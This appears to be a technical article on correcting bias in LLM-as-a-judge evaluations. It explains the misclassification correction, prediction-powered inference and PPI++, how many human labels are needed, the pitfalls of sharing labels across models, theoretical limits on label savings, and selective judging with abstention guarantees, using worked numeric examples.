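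In expert fields, the benefit of reasoning depends on the model and the prompt. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared judges' pass-or-fail decisions on proofs with reference grades. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement from 72% to 84%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at 84% when it used about four times as much reasoning as at its default setting, which quadrupled the cost. Ten of its 200 decisions changed, but as many moved away from the reference grades as toward them.

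*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an AI-written clinical note leaves something out. With a prompt found by automatic search, reasoning raised the score from 0.546 to 0.669. With the best hand-written prompt, which already scored 0.635 without reasoning, reasoning added only 0.013, well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement available from reasoning had already come from the better prompt, so the gains from prompting and reasoning can't simply be added together.

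## How can human labels correct the biases that remain?

Some verdicts will probably stay biased whatever prompt or judge model someone chooses. Often, though, the verdicts are used only to estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would accept. A sample of human labels can correct that estimate without changing individual verdicts, because it shows how often the judge errs in each direction. The labels also reveal errors that every available judge makes, which a consensus of judges would miss.

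### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, and call an answer good if people would pass it. (When people disagree, these methods take a majority vote or some other agreed label as the truth.) The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that it passes. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is good, the judge passes most of those and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

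$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ turns the observed pass rate $p$ into the true one:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an observed pass rate of 60% means a true rate of 0.3/0.6 = 50%. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, or 60 in total.

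The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Without a correction, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by $J$. This judge has a $J$ of 0.6, so models with true rates of 30% and 90% would score 48% and 84%. It overrates models with a true rate below 75% and underrates those above it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to LLM judges and added a confidence interval. If the judge grades $n$ answers, and people label $m_0$ bad answers and $m_1$ good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

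$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

More judging shrinks only the first term. The factor $1/J^2$ grows sharply as the judge gets weaker, from 2.8 when $J$ is 0.6 to 25 when $J$ is 0.2.

In simulations that used the example's judge, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the ordinary 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini judge six older models on pairs from Chatbot Arena, and computed the correction from the human votes on a random 10% of the pairs. The correction brought the average error in the win rates close to zero for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

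Developers can also use the same formula to help decide whether to release a model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. Suppose a model qualifies for release if people would reject at most 10% of its answers, and the judge flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. For a model exactly at the 10% limit, the judge would flag $0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 17\%$ of answers. The developer then tests whether the observed rate is below 17%, allowing for chance.

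### Prediction-powered inference

The misclassification correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores how many of the labelled answers were good, which is direct evidence about the model. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this evidence too. It takes the judge's average on a large set of $N$ answers and adds the average gap between people and judge on a labelled sample of $n$:

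$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ is the human label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge passes 6,000 of 10,000 answers, or 60%. On a random sample of 200 other answers, the judge passes 120 and people pass 100. The average of $s - \tilde{s}$ on that sample is −10 points, so the estimated pass rate is 50%.

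If the labelled sample is random, the estimate is unbiased whatever causes the judge's errors. Nobody has to know whether length, tone or plain ignorance was responsible. The variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}$$

The first term is almost zero when the judge grades thousands of answers. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree. In the example, the judge wrongly passes 15% of all answers and wrongly fails 5%, which gives $\text{Var}(s-\tilde{s}) = 0.20 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$. Averaging the human labels alone would give a variance of $0.25/n$, so the judge helps a little.

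A judge that disagreed with people more often could make the estimate worse than the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{s}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\tilde{s}}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{\tilde{s}}_{\text{labelled}}\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,\tilde{s})}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}$$

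With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. The best $\lambda$ in the example is about $0.15/0.24 \approx 0.63$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible in large samples. It also proves that even ordinary PPI has a lower variance than the misclassification correction.

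PPI also works for more complicated measures. In tests of search engines, people usually label single documents, but the score is for a whole page of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI to this mismatch and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

### How many labels does it take?

The formulas above give these figures for the example judge, assuming a true pass rate of 50% and unlimited judging. The margins are for 95% confidence.

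| Method | Margin with 200 labels | Labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification correction | ±8.9 points | 640 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | 384 |
| PPI | ±6.0 points | 292 |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points | 240 |

With this judge, the misclassification correction is less precise than averaging the same number of human labels without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers, the correction is worth using only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where judging is easier.

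They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the table. This case is unusually favourable because its observed pass rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. At a true rate of 50%, an interval of the same width requires 640 labels.

Choosing which answers people label can reduce the number of labels needed. After a pilot with ten good and ten bad answers, Lee and colleagues use the remaining labels mostly on whichever type adds more uncertainty. This requires a way to find good and bad answers before people label them, for instance from earlier tests.

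Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A margin of ±2 points would take about 1,500 labels with PPI++ and about 2,400 without a judge, and leading models often differ by less than 2 points.

### Can several models share one set of labels?

To save money, a developer might measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. Suppose a second model is exactly as good as the first but writes longer answers, and the judge passes 50% of its bad answers instead of 30%. Its observed pass rate is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$. The first model's correction turns this into

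$$\frac{0.70 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 67\%$$

The correction widens the gap between two equally good models from 10 points to 17. Dividing by $J$ restores real differences to their proper size, but it also enlarges differences in bias. With the second model's own specificity of 0.5, the formula gives the correct value of 50%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. Mistral Large judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to maths and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The benchmark's known answers replaced human labels. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

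| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Misclassification correction, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Misclassification correction, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

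In biology, Gemma was the better model, yet the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ between models before sharing labels. A clear difference rules out sharing, but sharing can still be unsafe without one. In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a gap that could be due to chance, and the shared correction still showed a false lead for Qwen.

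PPI++ picked the right model in biology but overestimated its lead. Fiedler links this to the judge's poor quality. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight and relies on the known answers instead, and a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to almost the same estimate, 13.7 points. The labelled questions may have suited Gemma 3 better than the other questions did.

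PPI can also give a wrong estimate when the labels are borrowed from another model, even if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Suppose the labels come from a weaker model. Only 25% of its answers are good, but the judge passes 45% of all its answers, so the gap is −20 points. Adding this gap to the observed rate of 60% for the model being evaluated gives 40% instead of 50%. The older misclassification correction would still give 50%, since it doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and prefer the misclassification correction for that reason. But a new model is likely to change both the mix and the judge's error rates, and only fresh labels on a random sample of its own answers protect against both changes.

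A compromise is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of answer. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version for judges whose accuracy is uneven. If a judge treated two models differently only because of answer length, the same human labels could then be used for both. But each group of answers needs enough labels, and the models may also differ in tone or formatting.

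### The limit on savings

Raw verdicts are least trustworthy when a new model is better than its judge. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing a model's answers with its own. A model that correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong, loses a point for each extra correct answer. Among such models, the best gets the lowest score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this and shows a milder version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions correctly, badly scrambled the ranking of the ten leading models when used as the judge.

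Their main question is how many human labels a judge can save once a method like PPI has removed the bias. They measure this by how many labels would give the same precision without a judge, relative to the number actually used. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human labels and the judge's verdicts, this factor is at most

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6, so PPI++ needed 240 labels instead of 384. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, to show that no other unbiased method can have lower variance than PPI++ in this setting.

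The theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it grades. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are right and $a$ the share of verdicts that match the truth. Then

$$0.5 \le a \le b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau_{\max} \le 2$$

However many answers such a judge grades, it can at best halve the number of human labels.

The limit exists because a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no more accurate makes at least as many of its own. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge also makes 100 errors, the saving is largest when the judge catches every wrong answer and rejects 100 good ones. Half of the 200 answers it rejects are then wrong, but people still have to find out that proportion. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. The factor approaches 2 as the model and the judge both approach 100% accuracy.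 A judge that passes everything would also be right on 900 of the 1,000 answers, but it would save no labels.

The limit assumes that labels and verdicts are yes-or-no, that people label a random sample, that the estimate has to be unbiased, and that the method doesn't try to predict which questions are hard. Comparing $a$ with $b$ also assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. If checking an answer is easier than producing it, a judge can be more accurate than the model it grades, and the limit rises. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

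In pairwise judging, $b$ is a win rate. Even an excellent model may win only half its comparisons with a close rival, so the judge is often "better" than the model in the theorem's sense. For evenly matched models, though, a judge that errs equally often in both directions must agree with people on 85% of pairs before the factor reaches 2. Because people disagree with each other on MT-Bench, no judge can match more than about 89% of individual votes there, which would limit the factor to about 2.6.

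In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues rarely found a factor above 2. On MMLU overall, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it remained below 2 for models close to the judge's level. Most results within MMLU's 57 subjects were also below 2, though Claude's factor exceeded 2 in six subjects when it judged GPT-4. Newer judges may save more labels on older or smaller models, but the theorem still applies to any new model that matches or beats every available judge.

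### Letting the judge abstain

A corrected average is no use to someone who needs each verdict to be right, for example to label training data. Selective judging keeps only the verdicts in which the judge is confident and leaves the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version with a guarantee. The user picks a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and a small risk $\delta$, and the method finds a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that

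$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled pairs.

To find the threshold, the method starts near 100% confidence and works down. At each step it counts the judge's errors among the labelled pairs above the threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It stops before that limit exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%, and 200 pairs are above the threshold. With 12 errors, the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the method can continue. With 15 errors, the upper limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold has to stay higher, even though the observed error rate is only 7.5%.

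The guarantee works with almost any measure of confidence, but the judge has to skip more pairs if the measure is poor. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4's own probabilities were overconfident and differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 points. Jung and colleagues instead show the judge a few choices by one human annotator, ask what that person would prefer, repeat this for up to five annotators, and average the resulting probabilities. This reduced the error to 10 points. The error was 11 points when the example pairs had random labels, so most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from varying the prompt. Real labels mattered more on a set of summaries, where the error was 4 points with real labels and 8 with random ones.

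To save money, Jung and colleagues used a cheap judge first and passed a case to the next judge when confidence fell below a threshold. The judges were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in that order, each with its own threshold. They used about 400 to 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Data | Target agreement | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
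|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

With $\delta$ at 10%, about nine splits in ten should meet the target, and they did. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on only about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 63% of the Auto-J pairs. On summaries, trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 90% confidence met the target in 42% of splits.

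At the 80% target on Chatbot Arena, the sequence cost 21.5% as much as sending every pair to GPT-4. A sequence without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much and judged 68.3% of pairs. Those runs simulated one annotator. At the 85% target, simulating five annotators instead of one raised the cost from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of one GPT-4 call per pair, while the share of pairs judged rose by only 2.3 percentage points. None of these figures includes the cost of the human labels.

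People agreed with the majority 90% of the time on the pairs that the judges accepted and 82% on those they skipped, which suggests that the judges abstained where the choice was harder for people too. Skipping harder pairs is sensible for single verdicts but can distort an average, as Dorner and colleagues point out. If a model wins 70% of 60 accepted pairs and 40% of 40 skipped ones, its true win rate is 58%, but its win rate on the accepted pairs alone is 70%. Estimating the average therefore requires human labels for at least a random sample of the skipped pairs.

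A guaranteed rate of agreement also does not limit bias towards a particular model, because at 85% agreement, the remaining 15% of verdicts could all favour that model.

The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by setting the thresholds on answers from some Chatbot Arena models and applying them to answers from others. The targets still held in more than 90% of splits, although at the 85% target the judges accepted 55.4% of pairs instead of 63.2%. This was a fairly mild test, since the users and kinds of question stayed the same.

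A larger shift in the mix of pairs could break the guarantee unnoticed. Suppose the judge agrees with humans on 95% of the easy pairs it accepts and 75% of the hard ones. If half the accepted pairs are hard, overall agreement is 85%. If a new set of models raises that share to 80%, agreement falls to 79%, though the judge's reported confidence may stay the same. Fresh human labels on a random sample of the accepted pairs would reveal the drop.
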